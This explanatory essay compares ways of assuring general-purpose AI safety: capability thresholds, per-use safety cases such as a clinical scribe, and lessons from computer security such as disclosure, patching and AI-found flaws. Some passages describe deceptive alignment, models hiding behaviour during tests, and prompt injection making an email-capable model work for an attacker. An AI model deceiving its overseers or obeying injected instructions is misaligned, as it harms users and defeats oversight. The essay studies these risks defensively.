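A capability threshold is attractive because it can limit the severity of harm across all uses at once. If a model can't help anyone design a pathogen, it won't do so even in uses nobody has thought of yet. The developer therefore doesn't need a complete list of uses, which ordinary hazard analysis requires but which is hard to produce for a general-purpose model.

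This works only if the tests bring out the model's full ability and the list includes whatever could cause the worst harm. A short list of capabilities is much easier to check than a list of uses, but nobody can prove that it is complete. Even if both conditions are met, the cap covers only the harms on the list, so a model below every threshold can still give a patient a fatal dose.

Once a model crosses the threshold, the cap depends on safeguards that stop people from getting the model to do something, rather than on the model's inability to do it. By mid-2026, several developers were reporting that their tests no longer ruled out high levels of risk from cyber or biological misuse, and they had added safeguards to the models concerned. Some companies had also revised their frameworks after models crossed earlier thresholds. Aguirre advises assessors to assume that people will remove any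 safeguard they can from a widely available model, which would leave no cap.

Ziosi and colleagues' objection that a threshold is only a proxy for risk applies even to a well-run test. Nobody can tell from a model's score on a virology test how many people want to make a weapon, whether they could get the materials, or how many would die. Some frameworks do connect their thresholds to general scenarios of harm. Ziosi and colleagues reply that these scenarios mostly show that harm is possible, and often neglect outside factors such as who the attackers are. The developer then has a hard time justifying any particular strength of safeguard, because it hasn't said how much harm the safeguard needs to prevent.

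They also find that developers often leave out a safety margin, although the EU's Code of Practice calls for one to allow for weak tests, failed safeguards and improvements in the model after testing. The frameworks also tend to judge each risk separately, so a model could narrowly pass on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation without anyone asking whether the combined risk is acceptable.

Aguirre's own proposal has a similar problem. He would limit the computation that goes into any AI model's output, starting at 10^27 arithmetic operations, because regulators can measure computation and enforce a limit on it. He concedes that computation is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

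The reply to the objection is to keep the thresholds and tie them to estimates of harm. Ziosi and colleagues describe one method for doing this:

1. Choose representative scenarios, such as criminals attacking small companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.
2. Break each scenario into steps, such as collecting email addresses, writing the malicious program and composing convincing messages.
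3. Estimate how often the attack happens and succeeds without AI.
4. Use test scores and other evidence to estimate how much the model changes each step.
5. Combine the steps into an overall estimate of risk.

Researchers have applied this method to nine models of cybersecurity risk. With such an estimate, a developer could set the threshold at the score where expected losses become unacceptable, instead of at a score that merely looks worrying. Cyberattacks suit this method because they happen often enough to provide a baseline. Rare catastrophes provide little or no data, and Ziosi and colleagues say that assessors may have to rely on expert judgement, which researchers haven't yet worked out how to use properly in this field.

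A defender of the thresholds could fairly add that a developer can test a capability before release, but nobody can observe the frequency of a disaster that has never happened. An imperfect proxy that triggers a safeguard in time may be more useful than a better estimate that arrives too late. This is a good reason to use thresholds for the worst harms, but a weak reason to rely on them alone.

Ziosi and colleagues point out that some risks, including those to fundamental rights, don't show up in a model's performance. Anthropic's researchers found a racial disparity in a language model's predictions of reoffending. A test for dangerous capabilities wouldn't have caught it, because a court could do serious harm with the model even if the model weren't good at anything.

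## The view that safety should be shown for each use, not for the model

A court that relied on that language model's predictions could imprison someone unfairly, while a lecturer who used the same predictions to teach students about biased data would harm nobody. Many safety engineers therefore ask whether a particular product is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. They consider "is this model safe?" a badly posed question, like asking whether a bolt is strong enough without saying what it will hold. A stated use gives engineers their usual starting point, from which they can list hazards, measure failure rates and look for ways to limit the damage.

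Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a well-known version of this argument in their essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). A model can't distinguish a marketer's email from a fraudster's, because the harmful part is often a link that the sender adds later. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse placed outside the model, for example in email filters.

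Part of the disagreement is about what "safety" means. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) points out that AI researchers use the word for a wide range of harms, whereas engineers of critical systems use it for the harm a system may do to its environment. By the engineers' definition, an unused model on a disk is neither safe nor unsafe.

### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call work on the model itself *upstream* safety and work on a product in its setting *downstream* safety. In their example, a humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who may move unexpectedly, so engineers limit the force it can use. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. An engineer needs to know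 where the robot will be used to choose between these safeguards.

Downstream analysts start with a hazard, such as a syringe pump set to the wrong rate, and work back to the faults that could cause it. Upstream analysts mostly start by testing what a model can do. The two groups are used to very different failure rates. Engineers of critical systems may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million operations, while attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards can succeed at rates of tens of percent. McDermid and colleagues add that whether a failure rate is acceptable depends on what the model is used for, and upstream frameworks mostly leave that out.

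A single analysis covering every product a component might go into would save work. A car industry standard allows this, under the name "safety element out of context". One of the three researchers advised on an electric motor for cars and found the approach difficult. A carmaker might fit a motor to each wheel, or one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or use motors only at the back. Covering all these arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual design, and a language model has far more possible arrangements than a motor.

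McDermid and colleagues still want to use upstream work. They suggest it could supply *deviation classes*, general ways models go wrong. Product engineers would then turn these into specific questions. For example, models can fail when conditions differ from their training data. An engineer taking a self-driving car from France to Germany would ask whether a road sign means the same thing in both countries, and whether it is the same size, since size affects how far away the car can detect it. McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative.

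### Writing a domain for a general model

Khlaaf has a more developed proposal, which is to write an operational design domain for each use of a general-purpose model. Khlaaf gives assessors five headings to fill in:

- the application, such as health or finance;
- the people involved, including those whose data trained the model;
- the *vector*, meaning the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as the training data or the user interface;
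- protected characteristics, such as race, age and disability;
- assets, such as data, money and equipment.

Assessors combine the headings and ask what hazards arise. In one of Khlaaf's entries, the application is health, the vector is training data and the protected characteristic is race. The hazard is that a skin cancer classifier learned from data that under-represented some groups, so it may miss cancers in patients who aren't white. She rates this 2B, meaning "critical" in severity and "probable" in frequency. The team then adds safeguards and rates the hazard again.

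Khlaaf compares her approach to aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, rather than "generic" vehicles for every purpose. She thinks it would be unproductive to insist on evaluating general-purpose models for all conceivable tasks before assessing any one of them.

The weak part of the rating is the hazard's frequency, the letter B. Khlaaf leaves open how to work it out, because the design of a learning system determines how it learns but not what it learns. Her method therefore helps most with listing the kinds of failure. To find out how often they happen, someone still has to test the product in realistic conditions, as IDx did with its retinal software.

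### A safety case for a clinical scribe

The usual way to bring such evidence together is a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, offer a template for AI. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded", and the template links four arguments:

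| Argument | Main claim |
|---|---|
| Ethics | The benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy fall fairly across everyone affected |
| System | The whole system, including the people who work with it, stays sufficiently safe both inside and outside its intended conditions |
| Purpose-specific model | The model meets the safety requirements that the system places on it |
| General-purpose model | The model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes |

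The ethics argument depends on the system argument, which depends on one or both of the model arguments. A company that adapts a general-purpose model for one job may need both model arguments.

Suppose a hospital wants a *scribe*, software that listens to consultations and uses a language model to draft the doctor's notes. Its safety case could start from the claim that the scribe is acceptably safe for drafting notes of routine adult outpatient appointments in English, provided the doctor checks each draft before filing it. The claim excludes children, emergencies and appointments with an interpreter.

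The **context** includes how people work in practice. Habli and colleagues describe a study of infusions in intensive care. The written procedure requires nurses to have a prescription before they give a drug, but in an emergency a doctor may ask for the drug first and write the prescription afterwards. Software that required the prescription first would hinder them. The hospital with the scribe would also need to know whether doctors actually read the drafts at the end of a busy clinic.

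To find the **hazards**, an analyst can apply standard guide words to the draft note, then choose safeguards and look for **evidence** that they work:

| Guide word | Example of an error | Possible safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The draft leaves out a penicillin allergy | Copy known allergies from the patient's record | Comparison of drafts with recordings |
| Commission | It adds a symptom nobody mentioned | Link each statement to a point in the recording | A count of statements with no source |
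| Too much | It turns 5 mg into 50 mg | Query doses outside the normal range | Tests with deliberately wrong doses |
| Other than | It records the mother's illness as the patient's | The doctor's check | A trial in which doctors review drafts with planted errors |

The hospital can then estimate how often filed notes will leave out an allergy. With invented numbers, if one draft in 1,000 leaves out an allergy and doctors catch nine in ten of these omissions, the error will remain in one filed note in 10,000, or 50 notes a year for a hospital with 500,000 appointments. The hospital can compare this rate with the rate for notes doctors write themselves and decide whether to accept it. The estimate holds only while doctors keep checking as carefully as they did in the trial.

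The hospital needs **evidence about the underlying model** only where its safety argument depends on something it can't test in the product. For example, the hospital might add a second AI system to check the scribe's drafts. McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations, so the checker could miss the scribe's errors. To rule this out, the hospital would have to know how both models were trained.

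A team that controls its own model can do much more. Habli and colleagues describe a program that learned to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The treatment includes vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. A sudden change in their dose can cause dangerous blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. The team defined a large change as more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The program recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients.

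The team then added a penalty to the formula that the program minimises during training:

penalty = λ · max(|ΔV| − 0.75, 0),

where ΔV is the change in dose and λ sets how much the penalty counts. It is zero for small changes and grows with large ones. The team also gave the program information about how the dose had changed. After retraining, it recommended large changes in 8% of cases. The test used records of past patients, so it doesn't show that patients would do better. But it does show engineers tracing a hazard from the ward to a line in the training formula, which a hospital that rents somebody else's model can't do.

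### What sector regulators accept

Britain's medical regulator, the MHRA, has been testing how its rules apply to AI products through a programme called the AI Airlock. Its *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* covers April 2025 to March 2026, when the programme received 51 applications and worked with seven candidates. One problem the programme examined was the scope of a product's intended purpose, which an earlier pilot had identified as critical and unresolved.

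MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* describes a discussion of this problem in February 2026 among people from industry, medicine, regulation and other fields. The document states that it isn't MHRA policy. The participants considered two products built on language models:

- **TORTUS** is a scribe much like the one above. Its maker has declared it a Class I medical device, the lowest of the risk classes. If it moved from recording what a doctor says to supporting diagnosis, it would probably need a new classification, but nobody has settled where that line lies.
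- **Nu**, from the digital health company Numan, is a health coach positioned as a wellness tool, so it isn't a medical device. Numan plans to have it explain customers' blood tests. Participants thought that interpreting a person's own results could make it one.

UK rules can therefore cover products that contain a language model, but only if those products have a medical purpose. A general assistant whose maker doesn't offer it for medical use can fall outside the rules, even if people ask it about their symptoms every day. Participants wanted regulators to judge what a product does, and didn't think a disclaimer such as "not a substitute for a doctor's advice" should settle the matter. They also counted "You have this disease" as medical advice, but not "You may have this disease". This distinction would be hard to enforce, because a language model may word the same answer differently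 from one day to the next.

They also noticed a perverse incentive. A maker that keeps its product within its tested scope may lose users to general assistants that answer anything. Participants strongly recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. Without such a rule, asking for a safety case only from medical products could push patients towards assistants that no medical regulator has assessed.

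Some duties apply to health software whatever its class. NHS England's mandatory standard, *Clinical Safety* (2026), requires organisations that develop or modify health IT to manage the clinical risks. MHRA's *AI Airlock Hallucination Simulation Report* suggests basing outputs on verified data and keeping human oversight, much like the safeguards for the invented scribe. BCS, the professional body for computing, told the MHRA that the present system doesn't suit AI that changes over time, and asked for controlled trials in real settings and mandatory monitoring after release.

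The nuclear sector is at an earlier stage. The UK's nuclear regulator, the ONR, commissioned *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) from the contractor Adelard, whose advice is not ONR policy. Adelard finds hazard analysis very difficult for current AI because nobody has fully specified what it should do and its reasoning is opaque. It recommends analysing the whole system, including the operators, before the AI component, and using AI where the plant can tolerate its unreliability. Many of the proposed uses are in design and maintenance, where the output may be easier for people to check. Adelard thinks it will be infeasible in most cases to assure systems that keep learning during operation.

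Adelard also expects off-the-shelf products will increasingly contain code written by language models. A plant could then depend on a general-purpose model's work without having chosen to use one. An analyst who looked only at how the plant uses the product might never learn that a model was involved.

In aviation, where each design is approved separately, a design can include AI components if the rest of the aircraft can contain their errors. Habli and colleagues give the example of a drone whose AI keeps it steady. A separate monitor blocks commands for unexpectedly large changes of direction before they reach the propellers, so the AI contributes less to the risk of a collision. Engineers can also have a simpler, conventional program take over if the AI performs badly. These safeguards work best where a monitor can recognise a bad output. Habli and colleagues note that this is hard for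 a program that identifies images, because there is no right answer available during a flight to compare with its output.

### Hazards that belong to no use

The scribe's safety case doesn't cover whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the hospital has no reason to ask. Thousands of products could each have a good safety case that leaves this out. Critics of the view can fairly say that some of the worst hazards come from the model and aren't tied to any particular use.

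McDermid and colleagues accept this, and compare such hazards to what aviation engineers call *particular risks*. If an aircraft engine bursts, fragments can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once, so engineers who check each system separately may miss the danger. McDermid and colleagues suggest that national AI regulators handle the equivalent risks from general-purpose models, as well as direct uses such as influencing elections. A shipping regulator, for example, has neither the legal power nor the staff to look beyond shipping.

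Habli and colleagues write that "context is key, but capability assurance is essential". They want assurance that a model doesn't hide its behaviour during tests or undermine oversight, whatever it is used for. But they argue that the harm from a dangerous capability also depends on who uses it and with what resources, so assessors still need to analyse the setting.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, go further and apply ordinary hazard analysis to the general-purpose model itself. They think that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without much of the method. An influential example is *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer and colleagues, which sets out 16 arguments a developer might use, such as that a model cannot cause a catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues give none of the arguments full marks for practicality, strength and usefulness with very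 powerful systems.

Feakins and colleagues object that arguments like these are mostly about the moment of release, when the developer tests the finished model, finds nothing unacceptable and calls it safe. Aerospace engineers also test their engines, but they consider a plane safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, not because it passed a test.

Their own example starts from the claim that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They examine two hazardous events. One is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the other is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each, the developer has to give evidence from development, release and the period after release. For weapons, they sketch the reasoning like this:

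1. The training data contain relevant material, and there are too many data to remove it all.
2. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse, using people's ratings of its answers.
3. This training is imperfect, so the developer adds another method that trains the model to reason about its safety rules before it answers.
4. A named person decides whether to accept the remaining risks. One is that training on people's ratings may make the model more inclined to flatter its users.

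This is a good answer to anyone who thinks safety engineers have nothing to offer on weapons. But its top-level claim is about a model, not a use, so it gives up the strict version of the view. It also brings back the problem of the unfinished list, because Feakins and colleagues chose two hazardous events as examples and say it is currently unclear which ones a developer should include.

They also have difficulty assessing severity. They write that if a release carried even a negligible chance of ending humanity, its severity would appear infinite. They turn to a principle in British safety law, which requires the person responsible to keep reducing a risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. But it is hard to say what effort would be disproportionate to preventing an infinite loss.

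### Building on somebody else's model

McDermid and colleagues say that downstream safety requires being able to see the design. The hospital with the scribe may be unable to see it, because its supplier may rent the model from a company that keeps the details secret. Guidance for English schools, *Generative AI* (2025), shows the resulting tension. It accepts that companies further up the supply chain will have to meet some of its expectations, but makes the suppliers of products that schools use directly responsible for assuring that this happens.

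The criticism from Feakins and colleagues also applies here. A product maker that tests a closed model and finds nothing wrong is relying on the kind of argument they reject from model developers. They want evidence about decisions made during training, and that evidence belongs to the developer. *What's Your Context* (2025), by the same three researchers, addresses this problem for engineers who build closed models into safety-critical systems. It warns that these models can be more complex than established methods were designed to handle.

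Product makers can partly make up for this by relying less on the model. The scribe can take allergies from the patient's record, and the drone's monitor can block a sharp turn. Neither safeguard requires knowing how the model works. Makers need to know less about the model when its wrong outputs can do less harm. This approach helps much less with a product whose whole value is advice that its users can't check.

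The model may also change after the maker has tested it. MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* warns that an update can affect clinical outputs in ways that aren't immediately apparent, even when the product's intended purpose stays the same. A failure rate measured before an update may therefore no longer be valid afterward, even for the same use.

The usual answer is to keep the safety case up to date while the product is in use. The hospital could keep a set of recorded consultations and rerun its tests whenever the model changes. It could also require the supplier to announce updates and keep the old version available until the tests are finished. These precautions are reasonable, but they work only if the supplier agrees to them, and the recordings may not include the case in which the new version is worse.

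The last difficulty is the amount of work, since every use needs its own assessment, which may need repeating after an update. McDermid and colleagues say that engineers mostly do classical safety analysis by hand, and that this is intractable given how many uses general-purpose AI has and how quickly it changes. They suggest automating some of it, perhaps by using general-purpose models to search for ways such models fail. Engineers would then have to make sure that the searching model didn't share the weaknesses it was meant to find.

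## The view that unbounded failure can be managed, as it is in general-purpose computing

Nobody bounded the personal computer's failures in advance. When IBM began selling one in 1981, it couldn't list what buyers would do with it. IBM and Microsoft also couldn't list the faults in its operating system, the program that runs a computer's other programs and manages their memory and files. People have since used personal computers for payrolls, novels, fraud and brain scans. Operating systems still fail, but society relies on them.

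People who argue from the precedent of general-purpose computing accept that nobody can bound the failures of general-purpose AI in advance. They would put more effort into containing failures and repairing them after release, as the computer industry learned to do.

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain explained why the industry didn't lock down its machines. In *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It* (2008), he calls a technology *generative* if a broad public can use it to make things its designers never anticipated, without asking permission. VisiCalc, a spreadsheet that two outsiders wrote for the Apple II, became a main reason for businesses to buy the computer, though Apple hadn't planned for it. The same openness let anybody write a virus. A manufacturer could prevent most viruses by selling appliances that run only approved programs, but Zittrain thought this would also remove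 much of the technology's value.

A general-purpose device can be placed under some control and still allow unplanned uses. Apple approves the programs that most iPhone owners can install, and outsiders still invent uses for the phone that Apple never planned. But the argument that restricting a general-purpose technology sacrifices its value applies fairly well to AI. A developer who limited a general assistant to a list of assessed uses would remove the generality that people pay for.

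### How people made computers tolerable

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder described how to protect data on computers that many people share. They admitted that techniques for excluding flaws were still a research topic and that "no complete method" yet existed for large general-purpose systems (reproduced in Bartoli, *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*). So they offered design principles drawn from experience.

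The best known is *least privilege*, which means giving each program and each user only the access the job requires. A document viewer needs to open a file but not to read the owner's passwords. Isolation enforces such limits. The operating system gives each program its own region of memory, and the processor blocks attempts to reach outside it. A fault in the viewer can then ruin a document without damaging the rest of the system, and the engineer who sets the limit doesn't need to know what the fault is. Home computers got this protection late. Under MS-DOS, the operating system of most early PCs, any program could overwrite any other.

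Isolation limits the damage from a fault but doesn't remove it. Somebody still has to find the fault and report it to people who can fix it. Under *coordinated disclosure*, a researcher who finds a security flaw reports it privately to the maker, who prepares a fix before either of them publishes the details. Since 1999, a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) has given each published flaw its own number, so that a hospital, a software maker and a security company can be sure they mean the same flaw. People who study failures in multi-agent AI have no such list, and two papers have used the number 2.4 for different failures.

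The maker then issues a *patch*, a piece of replacement code. Microsoft issues patches monthly, and its September 2026 batch dealt with about 964 numbered flaws, 104 of them critical, according to a count reported in FOSS Force's *Fresh Eyes on Old Code* (2026). But a patch protects a machine only once someone installs it. Kumari's *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (2026) reports on research by IBM and Red Hat that cites two measures of the delay. Companies took an average of 54.81 days to fix serious flaws in their applications. Another study found that fixing half of the flaws in components from other suppliers took 358 days.

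The last mechanism was to keep general platforms away from jobs where a failure could kill people. Sun Microsystems wrote into its licence for Java, a widely used programming platform, that it had not designed the software for running nuclear facilities. When aircraft engineers put programs of different importance on one computer, they partition it, giving each program fixed memory and fixed slots of processor time, so that a fault in a minor program can't take either from an important one.

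This boundary has not always held. Nobody had approved Windows as a life-critical system, but hospitals had come to depend on it for ordinary work. In May 2017 the ransomware WannaCry spread between Windows computers around the world, even though Microsoft had issued a patch two months earlier. It disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts, and hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments.

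### Does repair use up the faults?

If people keep finding and fixing flaws, a program should eventually have few left. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, doubted that this was happening. He worked out when it is worth reporting a flaw at all. Suppose that a researcher finds one and can either disclose it or keep quiet. Disclosure leads to some attacks, because many users don't install the patch, and the damage from these is C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, a criminal may find the same flaw with probability p_r. The criminal exploits it secretly, causing extra damage C_priv, until others notice and the public attacks follow anyway. Disclosure reduces the expected damage only if

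p_r · (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, the chance that someone else will rediscover a flaw (p_r) has to exceed 80% for finding and fixing it to be worthwhile. Rescorla assumed that people find flaws in no particular order. On that assumption, if a program has a huge number of flaws, a criminal is unlikely to find the same one a researcher did, and fixing it achieves little. The argument therefore depends on whether the number of remaining flaws is shrinking.

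Rescorla found no clear decline in the rate at which people discovered flaws in four operating systems. In 2006, Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, looked for such a decline in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. They used its complete record of changes to determine when each flaw entered the code. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the OpenBSD analysis to 22 years and added the Firefox web browser.

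| Study | Software and period | Reported flaws | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescorla | Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, to about 2002 | 39 to 111 per system | No clear decline |
| Ozment and Schechter | OpenBSD, 1998–2005 | 140 | Reports of flaws in the original code fell from 58 in the first half to 28 in the second |
| Shi and colleagues | OpenBSD, 1998–2020 | 263 | Fewer flaws per line of code over time |
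| Shi and colleagues | Firefox, 2011–2020 | 1,630 | The same trend, but almost ten times as many flaws per line as OpenBSD |

Repair worked on OpenBSD, but slowly. Of the 140 flaws, 87 (62%) were already in the code when the study began, and half of those took at least 2.6 years to be reported. Using the one statistical model of seven that fitted the data, Ozment and Schechter estimated that 67.6% of the original flaws had been reported by the end of the study. By the same model, people were finding an original flaw about every 20 days at the start and about every 42 days at the end.

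There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. OpenBSD is a favourable case, chosen because its developers cared unusually about security. Ozment and Schechter also had no measure of how hard people were looking for flaws, so a fall in reports could reflect a loss of interest. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that in Mozilla's software the number of people fixing flaws rose and fell with the number of fixes. Developers also keep adding new code, and Shi and colleagues found that recent OpenBSD code was not reliably safer than old code, so the improvement came mostly from repairing existing code.

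### What AI found in old software in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source developers access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own account, describes how its researchers tested the model. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, asked the model to find a vulnerability, and left it to read the code, run the program and check its guesses. Another copy of the model then reviewed each report to filter out trivial ones.

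One of the flaws, in OpenBSD, was 27 years old. When computers exchange data, each acknowledges what it has received. In 1998 OpenBSD's developers added a feature that lets a machine acknowledge separate ranges of data, so that the sender needs to resend only the gaps. The new code checked where each range ended but not where it started. This was normally harmless, but the counters that mark positions in the data return to zero after reaching their maximum. If an attacker gives a start point about two billion places away, the code treats it as both before the gap and after everything received so far. The code then deletes its only record of a gap, tries to attach a new record to the deleted one, and crashes the machine.

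This flaw was in the code for nearly the whole period that Ozment and Schechter studied, and it went unnoticed through two more decades of checking. Running the model on OpenBSD a thousand times cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen more findings. In FFmpeg, a program that many video services use, the model found a 16-year-old flaw that human reviewers and automated tests had missed, though Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to exploit.

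According to FOSS Force, Google also used language models to write automated tests for 272 open-source projects. The tests exposed 26 unknown flaws, including one in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. That flaw may have been there for about 20 years. Submissions to the CVE list of software flaws rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, but FOSS Force argues that this partly reflects better searching rather than worse software.

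The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models, and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it without releasing the details. He accepts that Mythos is finding many flaws, some of them dangerous. The precedent doesn't depend on which model is best. If several models can find such flaws, then well-maintained software had many of them all along, and people tolerated them partly because finding them took scarce experts a long time.

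Flaws are being found faster than they are fixed. According to Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026), partners using Mythos through the programme had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Anthropic's public tally for open-source software on that date, reproduced by Openwall (2026), listed 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers and 97 patched. Five months into the programme, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixed, or 0.8% of the findings. Some of the remaining findings may be trivial or wrong, but someone still has to check them.

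Most of that work falls on a few people. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, OpenSSL used to receive about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now receives as many as 70. Of just over 400 vulnerability reports in a year, 43 led to a published CVE entry. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports that the developers of curl, a widely used download tool, stopped paying rewards for flaws because so many reports were careless or invented. Google suspended its own reward programme for open-source flaws from October 2026. Some organisations are coping, however. Canonical, which makes a popular version of Linux, moved to a two-week update cycle because of the number of bugs AI was finding, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026).

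If anyone with a good AI model can find the same flaw, Rescorla's p_r rises, which makes disclosure more worthwhile. But AI also makes disclosure more dangerous. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's warning that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. In open-source software, the fix itself can be such a clue, because anyone can read it before most users have installed it. Under these conditions, disclosure makes sense only if patches reach users much faster than they do now.

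### A kernel with a proof

Isolation depends on the software that enforces it, and that software can have flaws. Carlini and colleagues report that the AI model Mythos found one in a virtual machine monitor, the software that cloud companies use to keep customers' programs apart on a shared computer. The flaw lets a customer's program write into the host's memory, although Mythos couldn't turn it into a working attack.

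Engineers have built at least one general-purpose layer to a much higher standard. A *kernel* is the core of an operating system and controls access to memory and the processor. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a computer-checked mathematical proof that the kernel seL4 does what its formal specification requires. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel's code can't crash or write to the wrong part of memory, whatever programs people run on it. Later proofs showed that seL4 also enforces the limits on what each program may read and change.

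The seL4 bound covers certain kinds of failure without requiring a list of uses, and it applies even to programs that nobody had written in 2009. That counts against the claim that generality alone makes it impossible to bound any failures in advance. But the bound concerns only the kernel. A payroll program running on seL4 can still pay the wrong person, and a user can still run a program that commits fraud.

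The proof also took roughly 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code, whereas the 1998 version of OpenBSD had 10.1 million lines. The original proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler and a small amount of hand-written low-level code were correct. It required a precise statement of what the kernel should do, and nobody has a comparable statement for a general assistant. An engineer could limit the files an assistant can reach by running it inside a partition that seL4 protects, but the partition wouldn't stop a person from acting on the assistant's bad advice.

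### Borrowing the mechanisms for AI

Shayne Longpre and colleagues made the most detailed proposal for borrowing disclosure, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They argue that reporting of flaws in general-purpose AI lags far behind software security, and they want three changes:

- a standard form for reporting a flaw, with agreed rules on how outsiders may test a model;
- disclosure programmes at AI companies that accept many kinds of flaw and protect researchers who test in good faith from legal action;
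- a shared system for passing a report to everyone it may affect.

The shared system matters because the same trick can often get past the safeguards of several companies' models, so a researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed. The broad scope also matters, because a nurse or an accountant may notice a failure in a use that the developer never thought to test, and at present may have nowhere to report it.

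Incident reporting collects cases in which harm happened or nearly did. The EU's AI Act requires it of developers whose models are classed as posing systemic risk, and volunteers have kept a public database of AI incidents since 2020. Reporting works best when people notice the failure and know its cause. The owner of a Windows machine that displays a blue error screen knows that something went wrong, but someone who follows an assistant's wrong tax advice may learn of the mistake from the tax office two years later and never trace it to the assistant.

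*Staged release* means giving a model to a few people before many. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months. Anthropic limited Mythos to selected partners at first, to give them time to start repairing important software before models with similar abilities became widely available. The limited release was less suited to finding faults in Mythos itself, because a few dozen organisations working on security will try only a small part of what the public would.

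Least privilege also applies to AI, since a company can limit the files, accounts and tools that an AI product may use. But ordinary access control relies on knowing who is giving an order. An operating system keeps a user's commands separate from the contents of a document the user opens, whereas a language model receives both as text, which is why prompt injection works. If the model has permission to send email on the user's behalf, an instruction hidden in the document can cause it to send email for an attacker. Restricting the model's permissions still limits what an attacker can do, but it doesn't help the model tell the attacker's instructions from the user's.

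### Where the analogy breaks

Everyone agrees that a program shouldn't write outside its own memory, and testers have a tool that detects when one does. When Anthropic used an earlier model to report 112 such bugs to the makers of Firefox, all proved real. No specification separates a general assistant's faults from its features in this way, so the developer and the person who reports a bad answer may never agree that anything needs fixing.

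The contrast is only partial. Ozment and Schechter had trouble deciding what counted as a vulnerability and whether to count some flaws as one vulnerability or several, and OpenSSL's engineers reject most of the reports they get. Some model failures, meanwhile, are clear-cut, such as revealing one customer's address to another. Disclosure should work nearly as well for these failures as it does for software, but much less well for flattery or biased advice.

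A programmer could fix the OpenBSD flaw locally, by adding a check on where the range starts. No line of code makes a model flatter people, so its developer has to train it further, which changes numbers that the model also uses for everything else. The retraining can make another failure worse, as Chen and colleagues warned, or it can be too narrow, as KataGo's training against ring attacks was.

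Developers can avoid part of this problem by adding a filter that blocks certain requests or answers instead of changing the model. A filter is quicker to change, but people can often get past it by rephrasing a request. A company that runs a model only on its own computers can also replace it for every user in an afternoon, whereas Microsoft in 2017 had to wait for hospitals to install its update. Such replacements are a problem for makers of medical products, who need the model to stay as it was when they tested it.

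A developer loses the ability to recall a model once it publishes the model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. It can release a better version but can't withdraw the old one. Ordinary software has a similar problem, since plenty of people still run old versions of Windows. But patching works there because the people who have to install the patch benefit from it. The owner of an unpatched computer is usually the victim when the flaw is exploited, whereas someone who misuses an open model, for example to write fraudulent emails, doesn't want a fix.

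### How bad the failures were

Apart from exceptions like seL4, nobody managed to bound the kinds of failure that general-purpose computing platforms could have, and nobody could cap the rate of failure. People tolerated this because the severity of failures was limited, often by things outside the software. Banks could reverse payments, companies could restore files from backups, and hospitals could go back to paper for a few days. Attacks also took skill, so fewer people could carry them out.

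Repair depends on those limits because disclosure, patching and incident reports all begin after someone has found a fault, often through harm that has already happened. This is acceptable if the first failure is small enough to recover from. WannaCry was expensive and frightening, but hospitals restored their systems and installed the patch. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, reporting the incident and fixing the model would not undo the deaths.

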